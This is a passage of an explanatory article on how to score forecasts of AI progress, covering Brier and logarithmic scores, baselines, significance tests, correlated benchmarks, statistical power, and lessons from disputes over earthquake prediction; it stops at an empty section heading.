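# How to Score Forecasts of AI Progress from Few Outcomes and Unstated Conditions

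## What does it mean to score a forecast, and why does AI offer so few outcomes?

To score a forecast is to measure, as a number, how well it matched what later happened. Meteorologists have done this for decades, and the most popular score comes from Glenn Brier's 1950 paper in the *Monthly Weather Review*. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to score than weather forecasts. People publish many of them, on topics such as test scores, computing power, and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most paid work at least as well as people can. But few of the important ones can be checked yet, and those that can tend to be right or wrong together.

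### Theories and the forecasts people draw from them

A theory of AI progress is a general account of what drives it. A forecast is a statement about one future outcome. One theory can yield many forecasts, and rival theories can yield the same forecast.

Two accounts from April 2025 show how large that overlap can be. AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, rests on the idea that progress will accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research. AI as Normal Technology, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity or the internet, with slow adoption setting the pace. Members of both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none, according to their joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both camps expected AI to match or beat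 human experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests for AI) within a few years, and both thought that AGI in a strong sense would probably not arrive before 2029.

If AI systems do beat the benchmarks on schedule, both theories gain support, but neither gains an advantage over the other. A shared miss doesn't favor either theory either. For example, both camps expected that in early 2029 AI systems would still be unable to discover new science on their own. Results from 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November, have already shown that expectation to be wrong, and the error counts equally against both theories.

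Forecasts also differ in form, which affects how they can be scored. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made an early attempt to classify them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They counted anything that narrows our expectations of the future as a prediction, and distinguished four types. Timelines and outcome predictions include claims such as "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000". Scenarios are if-then claims, such as that if human-level AI is cheap to copy and run, mass unemployment will follow. Plans are if-then claims about a project, for instance that people could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. Issues and metastatements include claims about the whole field, such as that nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of epistemology.

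The same paper is better known for a result that turned out to be wrong, though the four types do not depend on it. From 95 dated predictions, Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet column. The 62 entries counted as expert predictions were predictions that rested on "expert authority", and several people, including Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post of the same title. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still repeat the original finding in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

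For scoring, a slightly different sorting is more useful.

- **Dates.** A forecaster names when something will happen, usually as a median. In the joint essay Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI. A median of 2030 means a 50% chance by then, so 2030 could pass without AGI and the forecast would not stand refuted.
- **Probabilities.** A forecaster attaches a number to an event with a deadline. These are the easiest to score.
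- **Trends.** A forecaster extends a measured series. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, cite a famous success: Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and correctly projected that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.
- **Whole scenarios.** In current usage a scenario is a story with many dated events, like AI 2027, and no longer the simple if-then claim of 2012. Each added detail makes it less likely that the whole story comes true, so a sensible grader scores the pieces.
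- **Conditional forecasts.** These are the old if-then claims. If the condition never comes about, there is nothing to score.

### Putting a number on a forecast

Suppose someone says in January that there is a 70% chance of an AI system scoring above 90% on a certain test by the end of December. The outcome is whether this happened, as determined by a stated rule. The rule must specify which version of the test counts, who runs it, and what happens if its makers withdraw it. Such a rule is hard to write when the target is vague. Sempere reports in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that a colleague knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI".

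Even a precise measure can shift under a forecast. The research organisation METR estimates "time horizons", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. When METR revised its method, 

seven systems had results under both versions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared them and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. With only seven systems that figure is rough, but a forecast that named "METR's time horizon" and no version could settle differently depending on who did the settling.

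With the outcome in hand, the Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, though some authors put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

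The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero. The 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it comes true and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it fails.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
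| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. The Brier score penalizes a failed 99.9% forecast hardly more than a failed 99% one, while the logarithmic score penalizes it much more and gives a failed 100% forecast an infinite penalty. Logarithmic scores also make two forecasters easy to compare. The difference between their scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave to it. The forecaster who said 70% has a ratio of 1.4 against one who said 50% if the event happens, and 0.6 if it doesn't.

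Both scores are proper, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25, the same as reporting 50%. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, uses the chance of rolling a six with a fair die to show that the naive rule "your score is the probability you gave to the right answer" rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80 under that rule, while one who gives the true figure of about 17% averages only 0.72.

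A median date alone is hard to grade usefully under either score. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by that date, so its Brier score is 0.25 whether or not AGI has arrived by then. To learn anything from Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a grader would also need his probabilities for earlier and later years.

A score means little without a baseline, the rival forecast that a theory must beat. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) calls it the "forecast to beat". In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day gets an average Brier score of 0.25, and someone who forecasts 10% gets 0.09, where lower is better. A forecaster who averages 0.15 would look skilled if the baseline were the first forecast, but not if it were the second. For AI, the usual baselines are chance, no change and a continued trend. When test scores have been climbing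 for years, beating "no change" shows little skill.

### Calibration and p-values

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability near 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is useful but limited. If it rains on 10% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) makes this point and recommends reporting calibration together with the Brier and logarithmic scores. It also warns against using plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, as a main measure, because accuracy treats a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast as the same.

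Ten questions are too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events, exactly seven happen only 27% of the time, and about 30% of the time the count is five or fewer, or nine or more. If a poor forecaster gives 70% to ten unrelated events that each have a 50% chance, seven or more still happen 17% of the time. Calibration is even harder to judge in practice because real forecasters spread ten questions over many probabilities, leaving one or two questions at each.

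The p-value, which is often misread, is the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the baseline is right. If a forecaster gets eight of ten yes-or-no calls right and the baseline is a coin flip, the p-value is about 0.055, because a coin gets eight or more right in 56 of 1,024 equally likely sequences. Under a significance criterion, a theory is successful only if its results would be improbable under the baseline, meaning that the p-value is below a limit such as 0.05.

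The 0.055 is the probability of getting eight or more of the ten questions right by tossing coins. It is not the probability that a forecaster with that score was lucky. If 1,000 people answered by tossing coins, about 55 would score that well, and all 55 would be lucky. Subtracting 0.055 from one also doesn't give the probability that the forecaster's theory is true, and the number doesn't measure how skilled the forecaster is. The calculation assumes that the ten questions are independent, like ten coin tosses, which is often false for questions about AI.

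### Why the outcomes are few

More questions would fix most of this, but it takes many. MacKay calculates that over 100 evenly balanced questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten points still has a 16% chance of outscoring a perfect forecaster. AI forecasting seldom has close to 100 separate questions, for three reasons.

The events that matter most are years away. AGI is a one-time event, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it, and good calibration on next year's test scores may not carry over. Sempere suggests that this is because assuming things change more slowly than people think works over months but may mislead over decades. Waiting can even favour the worse forecaster. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, a forecaster who says 0% will score better every year than one who says 2% until the catastrophe happens, which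 takes decades on average. With one catastrophe in fifty years, their Brier scores add up to 1.00 and 0.98, which barely separates them. The logarithmic score does separate them, but only once the catastrophe has happened.

Forecasters of AI also have only one history to check against. A weather service can forecast a 70% chance of rain on hundreds of days and count how often it rained, but nobody can rerun the 2020s. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date, because it depended on insight. The date is now known. A forecaster who had given a 10% chance of a proof by the end of 2026 may have been shrewd or badly mistaken, and there is no second Riemann hypothesis to check against. Armstrong and Sotala proposed a partial substitute, which was to imagine that history had gone slightly differently in some respect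 that a model ignores, and to ask whether the model would still have held. This can expose assumptions, but it doesn't produce outcomes that could be used to score a forecast.

The third reason is that many indicators rise together. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the two belong to different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that every pair of the twelve benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and that a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. So a forecaster who correctly predicts high scores on twelve benchmarks may have been right about only one thing, that the next models would be better. In the extreme case, where ten forecasts all depend on a single event,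 getting all ten right is no more evidence of skill than calling one coin toss correctly, which has a p-value of one half.

These correlations compare models with one another, and Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank alike on almost any test, which pushes the figures up. A grader would want to know how far departures from forecasters' expectations move together, which neither analysis measures. Correlation still matters enough that Metaculus often changes a question's weight in a tournament when it is highly correlated with others. It affects the effective number of outcomes, which is the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

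Measurements can share a source as well as a trend. In Costa's audit of the public record up to August 2026, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard index of concentration, the 71 results are equivalent to having about 1.85 equally represented sources. Costa selected the systems and did not attempt a census, so a different selection could change the exact figure. But if METR's tasks are unrepresentative in some way, all 52 results share that flaw.

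### What the forecast took for granted

Even with more outcomes, a forecast is hard to score if it doesn't state the conditions it depends on. Armstrong and Sotala judged that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, depended mainly on a continuing market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. A forecast that only extends past growth mentions neither condition. If a war closed the main chip factories and growth stopped, one reader would mark the forecast wrong, and another would say it didn't apply in wartime.

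Such circumstances, which a forecast relies on but does not predict, are its background conditions. The assumption, stated or not, that they stay the same is called a ceteris paribus clause, Latin for "other things being equal". Anyone who offers a scored forecast as evidence for a theory of AI progress therefore needs to establish whether the result was luck and whether the forecast still applied.

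## When do correct predictions count as more than luck?

A forecaster who gets five yes-or-no questions right may have a good theory or may have been lucky. Evaluators usually apply the significance criterion, which means calculating how likely a record at least that good would be under a baseline such as random guessing. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the baseline is much harder, and arguments about whether a forecaster was lucky are often about which baseline to use.

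### The calculation at even odds

The test has five steps.

1. Write down every forecast, and the rule that will settle it, before anyone knows the outcomes.
2. Give each forecast its probability under the baseline, meaning the chance that it comes true if the baseline is right.
3. Count the hits once the outcomes are in. A near miss counts as a miss.
4. Work out the probability, under the baseline, of at least that many hits. This is the p-value.
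5. Compare the p-value with a limit chosen in advance, usually 0.05.

The words "at least" in step 4 matter because any exact result is improbable when there are many questions. In a million coin tosses, for example, exactly 500,000 heads is the most likely result, but its probability is only 0.0008 (D'Agostini, 2004, *From Observations to Hypotheses*). So a grader adds the probabilities of the observed result and every better one.

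Suppose the baseline is a coin toss. Four forecasts can produce 16 equally likely patterns of hits and misses, and only one of them is all hits, so getting all four right has a p-value of 1/16. Eight forecasts can produce 256 patterns, of which 1 has eight hits, 8 have seven, and 28 have six.

| Hits | Patterns at least this good | p-value | Below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1 of 16 | 0.0625 | No |
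| 5 of 5 | 1 of 32 | 0.031 | Yes |
| 7 of 8 | 9 of 256 | 0.035 | Yes |
| 6 of 8 | 37 of 256 | 0.145 | No |

With four questions at even odds, nobody can pass a significance test at the 0.05 level, however good their theory is, because even four correct answers give a p-value of 0.0625. With eight questions, a second mistake raises the p-value from 0.035 to 0.145, which is above the threshold.

### When the baseline probabilities differ

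Most forecasts are not at even odds. Take four unrelated forecasts with baseline probabilities of 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%. The chance that all four come true is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.016, so a perfect record passes here, although it fails at even odds. Exactly three can come true in four ways, depending on which one fails:

- the 90% forecast fails: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.002
- the 60% forecast fails: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.011
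- the 30% forecast fails: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.038
- the 10% forecast fails: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.146

These probabilities add up to 0.196, and including the perfect record brings the p-value for three hits to 0.21. The p-value depends only on the number of hits, so it is the same whichever forecast fails, even though missing only the 90% forecast is about eighty times rarer than missing only the 10% one. A grader who wants hard forecasts to count for more needs a measure that uses the probabilities themselves, such as the likelihood ratio.

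For long lists there is a shortcut, which Riedel (2018), in *Statistical Tests for Evaluating Earthquake Prediction Methods*, a paper written in the mid-1990s, recommended for earthquake predictions:

p-value ≈ 1 − Φ((N − μ − ½) / σ)

Here N is the number of hits, μ is the sum of the baseline probabilities, σ² is the sum of p(1 − p) over the forecasts, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, μ is 1.9 and σ is 0.79, so the formula gives 0.022 for four hits, while the exact value is 0.016. The approximation matters less now that computers can do the exact sum for hundreds of forecasts instantly. Both calculations assume that the forecasts are independent.

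A single correct forecast can pass on its own if the baseline probability is low enough. An event with a baseline probability of 2% has a p-value of 0.02 if it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) gave a 2.3% chance to an outcome that occurred in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. With the superforecasters as the baseline, someone who had forecast that result in 2022 would pass on this outcome alone, with a p-value of 0.023. The same forecast would fail with the tournament's domain experts as the baseline, because they gave the outcome an 8.6% chance.

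A correct long-shot forecast counts for this much only if the forecaster singled it out. If someone makes fifty unrelated forecasts, each with a baseline probability of 2%, the chance that at least one comes true is 64%. Step 1 accounts for this if all fifty forecasts are on the list.

### An earthquake alarm that should not have passed

Seismologists faced the baseline problem long before AI forecasters did. Large earthquakes are rare and come in clusters, and people who claim to predict them often point to a few successes.

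Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, applied a standard test to an obvious rule. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, anywhere in the world, the rule predicts another within 50 km and 21 days. To keep ordinary aftershocks from inflating the result, they counted a success only if no larger earthquake had struck within 50 km in the previous 21 days. From 2000 to 2004 the rule correctly predicted 85 of 2,013 earthquakes.

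To estimate how many successes chance would produce, they kept the alarms fixed, shuffled the dates of the earthquakes, and counted again. The highest count in 1,000 shuffles was 48, so the p-value was below 0.001. They repeated the test of the rule with a higher magnitude threshold and with data from 2004 alone, and its results were significant at the 0.05 level every time.

The rule passed the test because earthquakes cluster in time, a fact well known to seismologists that the baseline of shuffled earthquakes left out. Luen and Stark also object to keeping the alarms fixed while the earthquakes are shuffled. The rule issues an alarm after an earthquake, so if the earthquakes had come on other dates, the alarms would have too. Luen and Stark recommend leaving the earthquakes as they were and testing whether a proposed method does better than a simple rule like this one. They compare this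 to requiring a weather forecaster to beat "if it rains today, it will rain tomorrow".

### The dispute over the Greek predictions

The same issue came up in a long argument over earthquake predictions in Greece. In 1981 three physicists at the University of Athens, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, began reporting electric signals in the ground before earthquakes. Their method is called VAN, after their initials, and the predictions they issued from 1987 to 1989 became the test case.

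Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, tested every combination of the rules that the VAN group had used for calling a prediction correct. Under the loosest rules, which allowed 22 days and 120 km, 28 of 29 predictions counted as correct, but 547 earthquakes qualified as targets and the p-value was essentially 1. The lowest p-value under any combination was 0.17. When they reversed the order of events, they found that VAN predictions followed large earthquakes, with the same location and magnitude, more often than chance would explain.

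Riedel thought the p-values near 1 were suspicious because they implied that the VAN group had done far worse than random guessing. The most likely reason was that the count of targets included aftershocks that the group had never tried to predict. If so, the baseline was wrong and made the method look bad.

Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, tested an updated version of the rules against shuffled earthquake dates. Aceves, Park and Strauss (1996), in *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method*, sampled from the historical record of Greek earthquakes instead.

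| Test | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Kagan, Greek catalogue | 7 earthquakes predicted, 3.26 expected | 0.036 |
| Kagan, US catalogue | 6 earthquakes predicted | 0.116 |
| Kagan, Greek catalogue, mild removal of aftershocks | 6 predicted, 2.5 expected | 0.033 |
| Kagan, Greek catalogue, stricter removal | 3 predicted, 2.1 expected | 0.35 |
| Aceves and colleagues, full catalogue | 67.9% of predictions correct, 37.2% expected | 0.0006 or less |
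| Aceves and colleagues, aftershocks removed | 66.7% correct | below 0.001 |
| Aceves and colleagues, another aftershock model | 48.0% correct | 0.08 |

All seven rows concern the same three years of predictions. Aceves and colleagues concluded that the method was formally significant. Kagan concluded that its success might be due to clustering, or to the group adjusting the rules after seeing the results. Varotsos and Lazaridou answered in *Reply to "VAN earthquake predictions"* (1996) that Kagan had left out successful predictions and chosen an arbitrary magnitude cutoff, and that the effect remained after aftershocks were removed.

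Kagan's strongest evidence comes from a version of the automatic alarm. He declared an alarm after each of the 46 Greek earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, and this also predicted seven earthquakes, compared with 2.20 expected by chance (p = 0.004). Riedel had suggested measuring how much a method improves on chance by dividing its hits by its expected hits. VAN scores 2.1, and the alarm, which needs no electrical equipment, scores 3.2. The comparison is a little unfair to VAN, since Kagan chose the alarm's two settings after some experimenting with the same data. But VAN had at least six adjustable settings, which its developers had also tuned with hindsight.

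Rhoades and Evison (1996), in *The VAN earthquake predictions*, called the evidence inconclusive and argued that objective testing could not begin until both the VAN hypothesis and its baseline had been fully stated. Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, found that the VAN group's advance telegrams did not fully specify the predicted earthquakes, so every published evaluation had to rely on decisions made afterwards.

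### A baseline for a field on a steep trend

In AI, "no change" is about as weak a baseline as the assumption that earthquakes don't cluster is in seismology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores that AI systems would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. All five scores rose. Someone who predicted only that scores would rise would have been right five times out of five, giving a p-value of 0.031 if each score had an even chance of rising. But even odds make no sense here, because a record score can't fall, and records on benchmarks like these have risen for years.

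A harder baseline is to assume that each outcome is equally likely to land above or below the survey's median forecast. The result was higher than the median on four benchmarks and lower on one. A theory that progress would be faster than this crowd expected therefore gets four of five right, which gives a p-value of 0.19. Two of the four results were also only slightly above the median, at 1.13 against 1.1 on a test of machine-learning research and 40.7% against 40% on a mathematics test.

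The natural baseline is often that the trend continues. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to put many benchmarks on one scale, had a top score of 137 in September 2024 and 153 in November 2025. A straight line through those two points rises by about 14 points a year and reaches 161 in early June 2026. The actual top score on June 9 was 162. A forecaster who said in November 2025 that the top score would pass 158 by then would have easily beaten a forecast of no change, but without showing any skill beyond extending the line.

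But a grader who extends a trend has to choose which stretch of history to fit. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, so a line fitted to the years before that date is much flatter than one fitted to the years after. A bold forecast made in late 2024 looks brilliant compared with the flatter line but ordinary compared with the steeper one. A trend line also has no probabilities attached. To use it in step 2, a grader has to estimate how far such lines usually miss, for instance by extending earlier stretches of the same series and measuring the errors.

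"No change" can also be a strong baseline in other fields. On the 38 questions settled so far from the 2022 tournament, which cover subjects including energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, individual forecasters failed to beat either "no change" or a simple extended trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, but neither description fits AI benchmarks.

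*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared the platform's combined forecasts with an even weaker baseline than "no change", a flat distribution that treats every value in a question's range as equally likely. About 70% of the forecasts did better. This baseline is easy to beat, and how easy depends on the range the question writer chose. If the writer doubles the range, the flat distribution gives half as much probability to each value, so every forecaster's lead over it grows even though nobody knows more.

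Many published track records have no baseline. The annual State of AI Report marks its predictions for the coming year as hits or misses, and one of its hits for 2025 was that rivals would not significantly weaken Nvidia's position in AI chips. If that had a 90% chance under a sensible baseline, the hit is only weak evidence of skill. To judge how impressive such a list is, a reader has to supply the missing probabilities.

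### Selection among many forecasters

The p-value for five correct predictions out of five is 0.031 only if we chose the forecaster before the outcomes came in, not because of the five hits. If 100 people each make five coin-flip predictions, each person has a 1/32 chance of getting all five right. The chance that at least one person does is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%, and on average about three people do. Among 421 people, the size of the 2025 survey, the average would be about thirteen.

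One remedy is to set a stricter limit. To keep the chance of any lucky pass among 100 people near 5%, each person has to reach a p-value of about 0.05/100, or 0.0005. At even odds, that takes eleven correct predictions out of eleven, which is more separate outcomes than most theories of AI progress have produced. The other remedy is to test the people with perfect records on new questions, where a lucky guesser has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting another five right. Kagan asks for the same thing in earthquake prediction, with a learning period in which researchers may adjust their method, followed by a control period in which they may not. In AI, testing on new questions usually means waiting another year or more.

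The 96% figure applies only if the 100 people guess independently, and people who write about AI do not. If all 100 give the same five answers because they share a view, there is a 97% chance that none of them has a perfect record and a 3% chance that all of them do. Many people with perfect records may therefore be no better evidence than one. At the other extreme, if 32 people each choose a different pattern of answers, one of them is certain to get all five right.

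A single forecaster can produce the same effect by choosing what to count. If someone grades a worthless record in twenty unrelated ways, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05. Kagan notes that the limit has to be stricter when a tester has tuned the rules or tried several cases. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* recommends that forecasting platforms commit to a scoring method before collecting any data, because someone who has seen the results can usually find a method that favours the side they prefer.

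### What passing and failing show

Passing the test is evidence against the baseline, but it doesn't show that the theory behind the forecasts is right. The five steps calculate the p-value from only the forecasts, the baseline and the outcomes, so the same forecasts would get the same p-value whatever their source.

Luen and Stark complain that researchers who reject a baseline often wrongly conclude that the predictions have merit. The result may have been a fluke, or the baseline may have described the world badly for reasons unrelated to the theory. In AI, the second problem is usually more serious. For example, predictions can beat a coin toss simply because an existing trend continued.

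A small p-value doesn't make luck equally improbable. D'Agostini illustrates this with a medical test that detects every HIV infection but also flags 0.2% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 is infected, then among 10,000 people the test flags all 10 who are infected and about 20 who are not. A randomly chosen person who tests positive therefore has about a two-thirds chance of being healthy, not a 0.2% chance. Similarly, if sound theories of AI progress are rare among published ones, many of the theories that pass will have been lucky.

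With enough predictions, a method that is only slightly better than chance will produce a tiny p-value, so a statistically significant result can still be unimportant. Riedel expected many earthquake prediction schemes to prove "economically useless, but statistically significant". AI forecasters seldom have enough outcomes to have this problem.

Failing the test with few outcomes is only weak evidence that a forecaster lacks skill. Suppose a forecaster has an 80% chance of being right on each of five questions that the baseline puts at even odds. Only a perfect record passes, and this forecaster would achieve one just 33% of the time, despite having considerable skill. The test therefore has low power, meaning a low probability of detecting skill that exists. A theory with four correct predictions out of five should count as unproven, not refuted.

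### Why keep the criterion?

A test against chance can go wrong in many ways, but without one people judge by the raw hit rate, which is worse. Getting 28 of 29 predictions right is impressive only if a guesser would have got far fewer. Mulargia and Gasperini argue that any evaluation of an earthquake precursor has to be based on a test against chance, and the same argument applies to AI. If a theory's record is no better than a simple rule would have produced, the record is no reason to believe the theory, however persuasive it is on other grounds.

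The criterion also reflects the value people rightly place on predictions that risked being wrong. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) discusses a murder case, closely based on a real one, in which the defendant says the killer was Samoan. Only about 1% of the city's people are Pacific Islanders. A consultant then reports that DNA from the scene belongs to neither the victim nor the defendant, and that its profile is far more common among Samoans than in most other populations. If the defendant spoke before hearing of the report, it could have contradicted his story but supported it instead. If he had already heard of it, he may have made the story fit. Philosophers disagree about whether a successful prediction is worth more than an explanation of facts already known, but a forecaster who commits in advance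 can't adjust the theory to suit the answer.

Mortera and Thompson describe a risky prediction as one that would be unlikely if the theory were false. The significance criterion is weaker, since it requires only that the prediction be unlikely under one particular rival. It is therefore a minimum standard rather than proof, and the choice of rival matters much more than the exact limit. At even odds, seven correct predictions out of eight pass with a p-value of 0.035 and eight out of ten fail with 0.055, though the two forecasters deserve similar judgments. Graders of AI forecasts do better to publish the p-value itself, and to calculate it against a continued trend as well as against "no change", because a theory that beats only "no change" has done about as well as the automatic earthquake alarm.

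## How many outcomes does it take to tell skill from chance?

A significance test with few questions often misses real skill because its power is low. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means the test detects a real difference in skill of a given size four times in five. Power rises with the number of questions and the size of the difference.

### Two forecasters against a coin toss

If the questions are independent, the baseline is even odds and the p-value limit is 0.05, a forecaster needs at least seven hits out of eight to pass. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets all eight right 43% of the time and exactly seven right 38% of the time, so the test has 81% power.

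A forecaster who is right 60% of the time also has skill, but passes the eight-question test only 11% of the time. A test needs roughly 150 questions to detect this forecaster's skill about 80% of the time.

| Forecaster's true accuracy | Questions | Hits needed to pass | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 7 | 81% |
| 80% | 16 | 12 | 80% |
| 70% | 37 | 24 | 81% |
| 60% | 150 | 86 | 77% |

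Halving a forecaster's edge over 50% roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, so telling 55% accuracy from chance would take more than 600. Low power also makes a passing score misleading. If the 60% forecaster passes the eight-question test, they will have scored at least 88%, and anyone who takes that score at face value will expect far too much of their next forecasts.

These figures hold only if the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance. Someone who checks after every outcome and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will pass too many lucky forecasters, a problem that e-values solve.

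Showing that a forecaster's probabilities score better than the baseline's takes even more questions. Suppose the 60% forecaster reports 60% every time. Their Brier score beats the baseline's 0.25 only if more than 55% of the forecasts come true. The evaluator therefore has to distinguish 60% from 55%, which takes about 600 questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a general formula for comparing a forecaster with a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. At 80% power and a limit of 0.05, it comes to:

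n ≈ 6.2 × 4q(1 − q) × d² / a²

Here q is the true probability of the events, d is the gap between the forecaster's probability and the market's, and a is the forecaster's true advantage in average Brier score. With q at 50% and d at 15 points, an advantage of 0.02 takes 348 questions and an advantage of 0.01 takes 1,392. The same calculation gives only 14 questions for an advantage of 0.10, but an advantage that large is hardly realistic with a 15-point gap. A forecaster who differs from the market by 15 points and is exactly right gains 0.15², or about 0.02. For the advantage to reach 0.10, the market would have to be about 41 points from the true probability and the forecaster about 26.

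### Two forecasters against each other

In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Bosse, a researcher at Metaculus, simulated a contest between a perfect forecaster and some flawed ones. Each of 1,000 runs drew 1,000 true probabilities, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an outcome from each. The perfect forecaster always reported the true probability. The others reported it with one of four levels of random noise added. Bosse added the noise to the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because going from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change in belief than going from 50% to 55%. Bosse then used a paired t-test, which compares two forecasters' scores question by question, to check whether the difference in scores was statistically significant.

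The perfect forecaster's average logarithmic penalty was 0.501 and the noisiest forecaster's was 0.581, where lower is better. A forecaster with half as much noise missed the true probability by 6.5 percentage points on average. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference was significant on the test less than half the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of runs, and the one with half the noise did so in about 24%. These rates imply that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would need about 200 questions to detect with 80% power that the noisiest forecaster is worse than the perfect one, and about 800 for the forecaster with half the noise.

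A difference that 100 questions can't reveal is often still worth caring about, because a forecaster who is consistently ten points off could lead someone to a bad decision.

The same limit applies to real contests. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI bots on 99 shared questions. The professionals finished 1.25 points ahead on Metaculus's scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 ahead and a p-value of 0.247. In the previous comparison, 93 questions were plenty to show a difference because the professionals led by 20 points. Metaculus warns against reading the new result as a tie, and the wide interval supports that warning, since a contest of this size would reliably detect only a gap of about 4.5 points or more.

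An evaluator who finds no significant difference should say how large a difference the test could have detected. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), an experiment on whether language models forecast better after seeing one another's reasoning, reports this for its 202 questions. The smallest effects it could detect with 80% power ranged from 0.023 to 0.061 in logarithmic score, depending on the set-up. All four observed effects were smaller, so the three that weren't significant don't show that deliberation is useless.

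When a tournament has many contestants, winning it is a poor guide to skill. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 forecasters on 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate forecaster, and the most accurate never won. The best forecasters give almost the same probabilities and so get almost the same score, while the scores of less accurate forecasters vary more, and a few of them beat the best by luck. The effect is weaker if even the best forecasters make sizeable errors. Aldous also notes that real contestants tend to err in the same direction because they share evidence, which the simulation ignores.

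### A century of presidential elections

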